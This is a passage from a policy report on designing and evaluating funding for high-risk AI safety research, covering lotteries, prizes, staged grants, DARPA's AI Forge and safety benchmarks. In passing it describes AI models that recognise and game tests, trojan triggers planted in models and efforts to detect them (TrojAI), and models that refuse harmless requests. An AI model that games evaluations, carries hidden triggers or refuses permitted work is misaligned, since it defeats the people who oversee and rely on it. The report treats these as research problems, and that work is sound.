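The comparison has serious limits. HHMI gave its scientists more money as well as more time, and the title may bring opportunities of its own. HHMI's reviewers could also have noticed promise that publication records didn't show, in which case those scientists would have done better anyway. The study can't show which part of the award matters, or whether it would work for less exceptional scientists.

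Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tested one part of HHMI's approach in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey that offered American academics hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks, but not researchers without tenure. The overall effect of grant design was small. People may behave differently with real money, but the result suggests that HHMI benefited more from its choice of researchers than from the length of its grants.

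In AI safety, a young researcher on a two-year contract may need a secure job more than a longer grant. Funders also have to identify the right people when few in the field have a ten-year record. If they choose by fame instead, they will fund people whom companies and charities would gladly support, and the grants will add little.

### One enthusiast is enough

A funder that averages reviewers' scores will reject a proposal that one reviewer loves and four expect to fail. The simplest remedy is to let the one reviewer approve it. The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity, does this in its Villum Experiment programme, which funds small, unusual projects. Reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and each can use one "golden ticket" to approve a proposal whatever the others think.

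Each reviewer has only one ticket, so using it on one proposal means giving up the chance to use it on another. This makes a ticket more informative than a score of 10, which a reviewer can give to any number of proposals. The foundation can also work out in advance the most it could have to spend on proposals chosen this way. With 20 reviewers and grants of £100,000, the limit is £2 million.

A funder could instead adjust the scores to reward disagreement, but this easily goes wrong. Suppose the funder adds the standard deviation of a proposal's scores to their average:

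adjusted score = average + standard deviation

| Proposal | Five reviewers' scores | Average | Standard deviation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Long shot with one admirer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 10 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Project in which one reviewer found an error | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 |

The long shot now ranks above the safe project, as the funder wanted. But the project with an error ranks above both, because the formula treats a lone critic the same as a lone admirer. ARPA-E's managers avoided this problem by giving the most weight to disagreement when at least one reviewer strongly supported the project. A golden ticket also avoids it, without requiring a calculation.

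A reviewer can use a ticket to fund a friend, and hiding names offers little protection in a field where everyone recognises everyone else's ideas. A reviewer who alone favours a proposal may also be wrong. If reviewers can't distinguish real long shots from exaggerated ones, tickets will fund both. The funder should keep a record of who used each ticket, which over ten years might show that a few reviewers are unusually good at picking projects. I'd be surprised if a field this young could find that out much sooner.

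 Comparisons of how ticketed projects turned out are scarce, so the case for golden tickets still rests mostly on reasoning about averages.

### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the unsound proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 with its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 for ideas that might transform a field. A panel reads anonymous proposals and decides only whether each one is viable and potentially transformative, without ranking them.

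In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants. Of the 126 who answered, 63% supported the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% supported it for other kinds of grant. Most applicants did not reply, and those who had won were more supportive than those who had lost. The lottery didn't reduce the time people spent on their applications.

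The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly and decides most applications without a lottery. Its statisticians estimate each proposal's rank and the uncertainty around it, which depends on how much the reviewers disagreed. The foundation funds proposals that are clearly above the funding line, rejects those clearly below it, and draws lots only among those whose range of plausible ranks includes the line.

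In 2022, the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began a trial in which it awards grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among all applications that meet its quality standard. The Academy later reported more applications, and awards to a wider range of institutions and to more researchers from ethnic minorities. But the applicant pool changed at the same time as the method, so the lottery may have worked partly by persuading new people to apply.

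Choosing projects by lottery lowers their quality only slightly when review scores predict results poorly. For example, AISI could have drawn its 60 alignment projects at random from its shortlist of 101. If scores explain 1% of the variation in results, as Fang and colleagues found among well-scored NIH grants, a project chosen by rank would do better than one chosen by lot about 52 times in 100. If the panel could spot the two or three outstanding proposals, AISI could fund those directly and draw lots for the rest.

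A lottery can't fund a long shot that a strict feasibility test has removed before the draw. New Zealand's quality check is different because it requires transformative ideas. None of the three schemes has yet produced evidence that a lottery leads to more breakthroughs.

### Paying only for success

A funder that offers a prize doesn't have to believe anyone's proposal. An applicant who exaggerates a 0.5% chance of success into a 2% chance gains nothing, because the funder pays only after seeing the result. Outsiders whom a panel would ignore can enter on equal terms if they can pay for the work upfront.

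Prizes often can't cover the research costs of the teams competing for them. If ten equally good teams compete for a $1 million prize, each has a 10% chance of winning, so none should spend more than $100,000 unless it also wants the publicity or can sell the result. If the research costs each team $1 million, the funder would have to offer $10 million, and nine teams would still lose what they spent.

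Prizes for AI have worked best where the organisers could set a clear test. In August 2025 DARPA finished its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in software. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they could count how many each system found. Team Atlanta won $4 million. DARPA had also given seven small companies up to $1 million each to take part, which was sensible because a prize alone would have kept some of them out.

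Planting flaws is harder when researchers are studying an AI model that may behave well only when tested. DARPA warns in its AI Forge agenda that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and game it. A prize for making a model honest might therefore go to a team that had taught its model to recognise when it was being judged. The organisers need a test that neither the entrants nor their models can game.

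Several members of Congress want to make far more use of prizes. In February 2026 they reintroduced the AI Grand Challenges Act, which failed to advance in either chamber when it was first introduced in 2024. According to FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI*, NSF would run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million each, and at least $10 million for a breakthrough in detecting or treating cancer. NSF would choose the problems with DARPA, the White House science office and others. The money would come from other federal agencies, state and local governments, companies and non-profits.

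Most of the bill is about using AI to solve problems in fields such as health, energy and materials. Its safety component consists of competitions on problems within AI systems, including bias, explainability and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from). Provenance would suit a prize fairly well, since judges can strip or forge labels and see which method survives. Explainability would be much harder to judge because a fluent, false explanation can satisfy human judges. The organisers would need models whose inner workings they already understood to test entries on. A $1 million prize would also be too small to draw much new work from a frontier developer, though it might attract a few graduate students.

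An **advance purchase commitment** is a promise to buy a certain amount of a product at a set price if anyone makes one that meets a specification, so it pays for use as well as invention. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that companies developed three vaccines, that more than 150 million children received one, and that this saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But two of the vaccines were already far along in development when the scheme began, so the scheme is better evidence that such a promise gets factories built than that it gets research started.

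A government could promise to buy software that shows inspectors whether a data centre is training a large model, but it would have to specify the product before knowing what is possible. It could end up paying for something useless if it asked for too little, or set requirements so demanding that nobody would try to meet them. A company deciding whether to spend five years on development will also discount any promise that a new finance minister could cancel after the next election.

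### A small bet first

The final method is to pay for a cheap test, then decide whether to pay for the rest. Suppose a safety project costs £1 million, has a 4% chance of success, and would be worth £20 million if it worked. Its expected benefit is £800,000, so a funder that must pay in full upfront should turn it down.

Now suppose that the first £100,000 pays for an experiment. There is an 80% chance that it shows the idea to be a dead end. Otherwise the project's chance of success rises to 20%. The overall chance is still 4%, but the funder spends the remaining £900,000 only one time in five. The expected cost falls to

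0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = £0.28 million

and the project is worth doing. The option to stop is worth £720,000, almost as much as the whole expected benefit.

| What happens after the first £100,000 | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder always pays the rest | £1.00m | £0.80m | −£0.20m |
| It stops every dead end | £0.28m | £0.80m | +£0.52m |
| It stops every dead end, and half the promising projects by mistake | £0.19m | £0.40m | +£0.21m |
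| It continues with half the dead ends | £0.64m | £0.80m | +£0.16m |

The first row shows the usual failure. By the end of the first stage, an official has defended the project in meetings and a university has hired two people to work on it. If nobody is willing to stop it, the staged grant works like an ordinary grant but requires more paperwork. The third row shows the opposite mistake, which is likely when the early test measures something easy instead of something important.

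Howell's research on US energy grants supports small first payments, but the companies studied could look for investors after the first stage. A university team studying deception in AI models usually has no other source of money, so the funder must keep enough for the second payment.

A funder can stop projects often and still be as patient as HHMI, as long as researchers keep their salaries when their projects end. That security lets them report dead ends honestly, because a researcher who would lose her job over a dead end has every reason to describe it as promising.

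### AI Forge, a year at a time

DARPA calls the projects in AI Forge high-risk and high-reward, but the programme doesn't follow the agency's usual model. A Governing Council selects the projects, and a nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers them.

*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, describes the process. A university joins the forum and waits for a call. It may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one research challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. The council picks some teams for a Pitch Day and then chooses the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, whose team works for 12 months and then demonstrates the results to the council.

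The first cycle capped project budgets at $1.5 million, including overheads, half the $3 million that DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) had mentioned in June as a possible award. Computing does not count towards the cap. Teams estimate the cloud capacity or model credits they need, and the programme sets no fixed limit. This computing support directly addresses one of the shortages that keep university researchers away from frontier models.

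DARPA also wants to move quickly. It asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected and, if not, what had held them up. In *Emerging Technology*, the Federation of American Scientists had similarly warned that traditional procedures could leave federal AI research permanently behind.

Some of the rules work against unusual ideas. Each institution can submit only one abstract, so a university with a dozen interested groups has to hold its own contest first, and a strange proposal must get past a local committee before the council sees it. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project, which is fairly little for work that is supposed to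 produce results in a year.

A year is long enough to test whether a monitoring method still works on a larger model, but too short for most doctoral students to learn a field and contribute to it. The published steps end with the demonstration and include no second payment for a project that succeeds. DARPA hopes that companies will then invest. If they don't, the team can apply again under a later call, but only if its idea fits that call's challenges.

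NSF and its partners planned to revise those challenges every six months. The first list had 15 challenges in three areas. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine in four areas for the second cycle. One of the nine is to control AI systems that carry out research on their own. The new fourth area, AI assurance, covers checking AI systems' scientific results and deciding whether a system still deserves trust as conditions change. Frequent revision keeps the agenda up to date, but a team may spend six months preparing for a challenge that the next list drops.

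AI Forge, DARPA's forum, does not appear to have announced any awards yet. It had closed its first cycle by late August 2026, when GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. On 25 November the forum's front page still named no winners, but it also listed a new schedule as due on 23 October, so it may have been out of date. The council could also have chosen teams that are still negotiating contracts.

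A Department of War announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists $40 million next to AI Forge among the areas where the department and NSF plan to work together, but doesn't specify how many years that covers. If all of it went to projects at the first cycle's cap, it would fund 26.

### Which method for which problem

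No study has tested all six methods on the same pool of proposals, and none of the outcome studies is about AI safety. The matches below therefore combine evidence from other fields with a judgement about what each kind of safety research needs.

| Safety problem | Method that suits it | Evidence for the method |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering towards a goal that may move, such as verified software | Programme manager | Good on how managers choose, weak on whether they choose better |
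| Theory about systems that don't exist yet | Long support for people | One careful comparison, which can't separate time from money and selection |
| An idea that divides schools of thought | Golden ticket | Little on results |
| Many small, sound proposals from little-known teams | Partial lottery | Fair on acceptance and who wins, little on discoveries |
| A task with a hidden and reliable test, such as finding planted flaws | Prize | Successful competitions, but few controlled comparisons |
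| A tool that people can specify but nobody will buy | Purchase commitment | One large vaccine scheme, mostly for late-stage products |
| A new method with a cheap early experiment | Small first payment | Strongest, from near-random comparisons of energy companies |

Small first payments suit experiments best, such as testing whether a monitor detects sabotage by an AI agent. Funders should be more cautious about using them for theory, where six months without a result is very weak evidence that an idea is bad.

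Some problems need different funding methods at different stages. A funder can't run a useful prize for detecting deceptive models until someone has built a test that such models can't recognise. It could first give ten teams £100,000 each to try to build one, then fund further work on the two most promising tests and keep the final version secret. It could then offer a prize to anyone whose detector passes. If none of the ten tests worked, the funder would have spent £1 million but avoided offering a prize that rewarded the wrong thing.

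## How to tell whether safety grants produced safety

AISI's final check on an Alignment Project grant shows whether the team delivered what it promised. It is much harder to find out whether the work made any AI system safer, and the usual measures of research success are little help.

### Why the usual measures mislead

Paper and citation counts measure how much research a programme produced and how many other researchers noticed it, but not whether the research holds up. In work on fooling image classifiers, for example, attacks kept getting stronger against the available defences, according to DARPA's *GARD*. A paper that proposes a defence and a paper that breaks it each add one to the paper count. The second will also cite the first, so the failed defence gains a citation.

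The share of projects that succeed can also mislead. Sixty projects with a 2% chance of success each would produce about 59 failures on average. If a programme of supposed long shots reports that 90% of its projects met their goals, the goals were probably modest or the projects weren't long shots. Officials who must defend a 98% failure rate will be tempted to redefine success.

Prevented accidents leave no record. If research halved the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 82% to 90%, so ten such years would be weak evidence that the research had worked.

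### Safety scores that rise by themselves

Benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, give a funder a number much sooner. But many safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, whether or not anyone has done safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. The paper lists grant applications among the causes, because researchers can describe ordinary capability work as safety work if that is what funders want. Safety grants can therefore encourage this mislabelling, which makes it harder to tell whether the grants improved safety.

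To find out how closely a safety benchmark follows capability, they did the following:

1. They put the scores of many models on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, into a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
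3. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component (PC1). Model i's capability score is (B · PC1)ᵢ.
4. They ranked the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

If there are n models and no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the correlation is

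ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For example, suppose the five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and, in the same order, 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Among 26 chat models, the capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. Capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability about as strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. About half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability.

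| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
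| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the values are out of date, but a grant-maker can repeat the calculation with current models.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability, a rising score is weak evidence that a grant worked. A team whose score went from 60 to 75 in two years may simply have switched to a newer model. The team could still show that its method works by testing the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring this comparison would last, because researchers have dropped similar rules before. They prefer benchmarks on which capability doesn't help. But a funder can enforce the rule by making the comparison a condition of payment.

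A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that greater capability caused the higher safety scores. The companies that spend most on training may also spend most on safety, in which case both scores would rise together even if safety research caused the improvement in safety.

A low correlation with capability means that something else explains most of the differences between models' scores, but it need not be safety. Random scores would also have a correlation of about zero. A strongly negative correlation is more useful because it suggests a problem that gets worse as models improve, which is a good reason to fund work on it. Sometimes, though, the benchmark's design guarantees a negative correlation. For example, a model that knows more biology will also know more dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example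 of GPT-5, which may rate worse than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design a weapon.

### What later studies added

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that some safety benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with each other. In one item from BBQ, a bias test, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

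Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a grantee could improve a refusal score by making a model refuse almost everything. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that eight safety benchmarks across 134 models reflected three separate abilities, so one overall safety score would hide differences among them.

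More capable models still aren't safer on every measure. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in concrete situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

Small samples can produce impressive correlations by chance. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A grant-maker should be suspicious of any correlation based on a handful of models, including one that a grantee offers as proof that its benchmark is unrelated to capability.

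### What four public programmes delivered

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme worked on defences against inputs that an attacker alters to fool a model, often too slightly for a person to notice. Most defences worked only against particular attacks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. GARD aimed to stop broad categories of attacks. Its researchers, from IBM, Google, MITRE and elsewhere, released software tools, a dataset and training materials. One tool, Armory, lets other teams run repeatable tests of a defence against known attacks (DARPA, 2021).

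A DARPA official described GARD's defences as state of the art, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported that some of the tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He also told ClearanceJobs (2024) that some of the new algorithms came from work with Google researchers. The transfer shows that the Pentagon office was willing to take the tools, but not that any military system now resists attack.

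GARD seems to have picked a problem that better models alone wouldn't have solved. Among 63 image classifiers trained to resist attack, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between ordinary accuracy and resistance to a standard attack. The correlation between ordinary accuracy and performance on images that are naturally hard to classify was 0.98.

TrojAI has left a much fuller record. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, began the programme in 2020 to study hidden triggers, or "trojans". A model with a trojan behaves normally until its input contains a certain phrase or image, then does what an attacker wants. IARPA first wanted ways to detect trojans, and in 2022 it extended the programme to removing them.

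Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software to NIST, the US standards agency, which tested them on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Some teams looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, which was fast but became less reliable as models grew. Others worked backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which took more computing but did better in most of the later rounds.

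The report acknowledges several shortcomings. Detectors often fitted the quirks of one round and did worse on the next. Nobody found a way to remove a trojan completely without risking damage to the model. Clean models sometimes learned accidental shortcuts that looked like trojans. Reese and colleagues call the older detection methods obsolete for large language models. The programme also didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

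Even a hidden test covers only the attacks that the testers think of. One TrojAI study of language models measured how well a simple detector separated inputs that set off a trojan from those that didn't, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The detector scored 0.998 when the malicious output came straight after the trigger. When the testers had trained the models to produce that output anywhere after the trigger, the average score fell to 0.865.

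Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI achieved its core objectives. That may be fair for the image models of 2019, but many of these researchers worked on the programme or received its funding. A funder of long shots should still value the report's list of failures, which could save the next programme several years.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals, asked for systems that withstand extreme events and for ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. NSF announced $10.9 million for the research, which ExecutiveGov reported would go to 11 projects, or about $1 million each. This may not be the total, because the call had deadlines in both May 2023 and January 2024. The charity Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. The announcements describe what the projects would do, such as developing learning algorithms that take account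 of safety, so they can't show whether the projects succeeded.

The same is true of the AI Security Institute's Systemic Safety Grants, which cost at most £4 million. The institute expected 12 months of work on the 20 projects to produce insights that would help society withstand AI failures. A benchmark would be a poor way to judge most of them. For Carl Macrae's work on investigating AI incidents, a better sign of success would be a regulator or hospital that used his process to find the cause of a failure and changed something as a result.

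All of these accounts come from funders, the people they paid, or reporters quoting officials, so none is an independent assessment. It is unclear whether one exists for any of the four programmes, or how much GARD and TrojAI cost in total.

### Designs that could answer the question

Earlier studies of energy and medical grants compared projects just above the funding line with those just below it. A safety funder could do the same if it kept every applicant's score and tracked rejected projects as carefully as funded ones. The method would be harder to use for the Alignment Project because each partner could apply its own criteria, so a proposal's rank may not have decided whether it was funded. The method also reveals little about projects far above the line, so it will miss most of a programme's value if that value comes from its two best long shots.

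Choosing among near-equal proposals by lottery gives a cleaner comparison, since only chance separates winners from losers. It also deals with the safetywashing problem, because both groups' scores rise as they get access to better models. A difference between the groups therefore suggests that the grant had an effect.

**Recorded forecasts** test whether reviewers can pick good projects. Before the award, each reviewer writes down the chance that a project will achieve a particular result. The funder later calculates the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. For long shots, the score barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. If 2% of projects succeed, a reviewer who always says 2% will average 0.0196, and one who always says 0% will average 0.0200. Reviewers should therefore forecast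 results with closer to an even chance, such as whether the first experiment will justify a second payment. Forecasts still can't show that the grant caused the result.

Adoption by developers is the closest measure of real safety, because a method protects nobody until someone uses it. But developers may not disclose what they use, and they have the strongest reason to adopt methods that also make their products more capable. Widely used methods can also be flawed. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have scored 0.69 on its main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. A funder should therefore ask for results from the same model before and after a developer adopts a method.

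### A random draw, step by step

To measure the effect of its grants in another round with 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 awards, AISI could proceed like this:

1. The panel funds the 30 best proposals outright, rejects the 11 weakest, and puts the other 60 into a draw.
2. Before the draw, AISI publishes one main outcome and a date for measuring it. For example, within three years, has the team produced a method that passes a hidden test on a model chosen by the testers?
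3. AISI draws 30 winners at random.
4. It follows all 60 teams, pays the losers a small fee to report back, and records any money they receive from elsewhere.
5. Testers who don't know which teams won assess the results, and AISI compares the two groups.

The number of teams needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of losers and winners. The 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists.

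| Situation | Losers who succeed | Winners who succeed | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants have an enormous effect | 20% | 55% | 27 |
| Grants double the success rate | 20% | 40% | 79 |
| The same, but half the losers find equivalent money elsewhere | 30% | 40% | 354 |
| The outcome is a rare breakthrough | 0.5% | 2% | About 860 |

With 30 teams in each group, AISI could reliably detect only a very large effect. Even if its grants doubled the success rate, the study would have only about a four in ten chance of detecting the difference, so finding no clear difference would be weak evidence that the grants didn't work. AISI also needs to record other funding because, as the third row shows, the difference becomes harder to detect as more losing teams find money elsewhere. No safety programme is nearly large enough to measure its effect on breakthroughs this way.

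AISI could learn more from the same number of teams if the testers graded each result instead of only passing or failing it. It would then need about 63 teams in each group to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. But a single breakthrough could be worth more than everything else in the round, and an average grade wouldn't reflect that.

Making smaller grants would help more. Seventy-nine first payments of £100,000 would be enough to detect a doubling of the success rate, if few unfunded applicants found money elsewhere. They would cost £7.9 million, well below the £27 million the Alignment Project awarded. The outcome measured would have to be something a team can achieve with £100,000, such as a first experiment that outside testers can repeat.

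AISI could also combine three draws of 60 proposals each, giving 90 winning and 90 losing teams, or pool its results with those of other funders. The funders would need to agree in advance on the outcome to measure and keep their tests similarly difficult as models changed. They would also need every applicant's permission for the follow-up before the winners were known, because losing teams have little reason to agree afterwards.

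## Waste: what competition, delay and interruption cost

A safety grant can fail without wasting anything. A funder of long shots should expect most of them to fail, and paying for those failures is part of funding the few that work. Waste is spending that the funder could have cut without reducing the chance of a good result. A third week spent polishing a grant application is probably waste, but an experiment that was worth trying isn't, even if it finds nothing.

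Most waste in public research is hard to see because it falls on people such as losing applicants and doesn't appear in the funder's accounts. Critics tend to count failed projects, which are easier to see. A failed project can also become waste later, if nobody publishes the result and another team repeats the work.

### What it costs to apply

The best-known estimate of application costs comes from *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (2013), in which Danielle Herbert, Adrian Barnett and two colleagues surveyed researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical funder the year before. They estimated that the funder's 3,727 proposals had taken 550 working years to prepare, or about 34 working days each, at a cost of A$66 million in salaries. Only about one proposal in five was funded. Researchers who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win funding, which suggests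 that much of the extra time did not help even them. The figures are approximate because they rely on researchers' memories of how long they spent.

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom offered an explanation in 2019, using the economic theory of contests. In their model, each researcher has an idea of a certain value and decides how much work to put into the proposal. Good ideas take less effort to turn into strong proposals, so they tend to rank higher, which helps the funder choose. But the work takes time, and much of it only moves one applicant past another. Suppose two equally good teams each spend five days on their proposals and have an even chance of winning. If one spends another five days to get ahead, the other has to do the same to keep up, and together they have spent ten more days without changing either team's chances.

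Competition is most wasteful when few proposals can win. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the effort lost in writing proposals could then be worth about as much as all the science the programme paid for. If researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige, they will put more effort into proposals than the science is worth, and a small programme could even set science back. These results depend on how much of the writing is useful in itself, since planning an experiment carefully is part of doing it well.

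The Alignment Project's numbers show how much the design of a competition matters. Suppose the first-stage form took each team 5 days, the full proposal took another 20, and a researcher's day costs £400. The 800 first-stage applications would have taken 4,000 days and the 101 full proposals 2,020 days. The total cost is

(800 × 5 + 101 × 20) × £400 ≈ £2.4 million

or about 9% of the £27 million awarded. Losing teams would have paid three-quarters of it.

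| Design | Days of work | Cost | Share of £27m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, as AISI did it | 6,020 | £2.4m | 9% |
| All 800 teams complete both forms | 20,000 | £8.0m | 30% |
| All 800 teams spend as long as the Australians did | 27,200 | £10.9m | 40% |
| Two stages, but the easy first form attracts 1,600 teams | 10,020 | £4.0m | 15% |
| Two stages, and the first form takes only one day | 2,820 | £1.1m | 4% |

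These costs depend on the number of applicants rather than the size of the fund. With the original £15 million fund, the same two-stage competition would have cost the equivalent of 16% of the money.

Some of the time was probably well spent. The UK AI Security Institute says shortlisted teams worked with its staff to improve their plans, including their explanation of how the research would make a difference. If that improved the 60 projects that went ahead, the time spent on it should count as part of the research rather than as waste. The 41 shortlisted teams that lost may also have benefited, but only if they found money elsewhere.

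A short first form is the obvious remedy, and it can be much shorter than AISI's. The Astralis Foundation says its initial form should take under an hour for someone who already has a project idea. If 800 teams each spent an hour on a form, the total cost would be about £43,000. But reviewers would learn very little before rejecting most applicants, so they might rely on what they can see quickly, such as a famous university. In theory, a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check should also help, since nobody gains by polishing a proposal more than it needs to pass. But New Zealand's lottery didn't reduce the time that applicants spent, perhaps because they still had to pass the check.

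### Cheaper reading and cheaper writing

Funders can also create more work by trying to save their own time. *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a British cybersecurity competition, funded by UKRI, used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before a person had read them. Academics objected. Ten days after that report, CRANE, which ran the competition, said it would reassess every application, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The shortcut therefore led to a second round of assessment and reduced applicants' trust.

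Even an AI tool that rejected proposals without error would have reduced only the cost of reading them, because applicants would already have written them. If two people had each spent half an hour on each of AISI's 800 first-stage forms, the reading would have cost about £43,000. Writing the forms would have cost £1.6 million under the assumptions above.

Applicants can also use AI, but this may not reduce the total work either. If AI cut the first form from five days to one but attracted four times as many applications, teams would spend 3,200 days on the form instead of 4,000, while reviewers would have four times as much to read. Funders would then have a stronger reason to screen applications with AI, and applicants would have a reason to write whatever the tool scores highly. Limiting applications per institution would prevent this increase, but the first competition would then take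 place inside the university, as it does under AI Forge's limit.

### Paperwork and overheads

Winning a grant brings more administrative work. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of American agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce this work, has surveyed thousands of lead researchers on federal grants. They estimated that administrative requirements took up 42% of their time on federally funded research in both 2005 and 2012, and 44% in 2018. These figures include writing proposals and reports, so they overlap with the application burden described above. The researchers may also have overestimated time they resented. Not all of it is waste, because some of the rules protect patients or prevent fraud.

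A rule that prevents waste is worth having only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a funder requires approval for every purchase over £500, and each request takes two hours of work, worth about £107. If these purchases average £1,000 and one in a hundred would otherwise be improper, each check prevents £10 of misspending on average. The funder can report that it stopped the improper purchases, but the checks cost more than ten times what they saved.

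The same test applies to AISI's monthly milestone reports. Suppose each report takes a team one day to write and an official half a day to check. For 60 projects over a year, that comes to £432,000, or 1.6% of the £27 million. This is reasonable if monthly reports prevent at least that much waste, for example by revealing early that a project has stalled. Quarterly reports would cost a third as much but could leave a stalled project running for two more months. AISI asks Challenge Fund grantees for regular meetings and progress updates on financial and other measures, according to its *Grants* page.

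AISI pays grantees in arrears, which protects the taxpayer but means grantees fund the work themselves until they are paid. A team with a £450,000, one-year project spends £37,500 a month. If AISI pays a month after each month ends, the team must cover two months of spending, or £75,000, before the first payment arrives. A new non-profit may have to borrow that or not apply. AISI could routinely pay small teams in advance and check a random sample afterwards, accepting that it will sometimes fail to recover money from a team that misused it.

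AISI's non-negotiable contract also saves time by avoiding months of correspondence between lawyers. The AI Security Institute instructions gave winners one week to sign it, while the UK AISI guidance gave them two. But a university that can't accept one of the clauses has no way to change it.

The larger argument in the United States is over indirect costs, the shared expenses that a university can't assign to one project, such as buildings, security, accounting and safety inspections. Each university negotiates a rate with the government, which adds that percentage of most of a project's direct costs to the grant. In February 2025, NIH announced a flat rate of 15%, although many universities had rates above 50%. NIH said this would save more than $4 billion a year. Universities, states and medical schools sued, and a federal court blocked the change.

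AI Forge caps funding at $1.5 million per project, including overheads. A university would have $1 million for the research itself at an overhead rate of 50%, and $1.3 million at 15%. The lower rate looks like it provides 30% more research from the same grant, and people who favour lower rates point out that charities often pay 15% or less.

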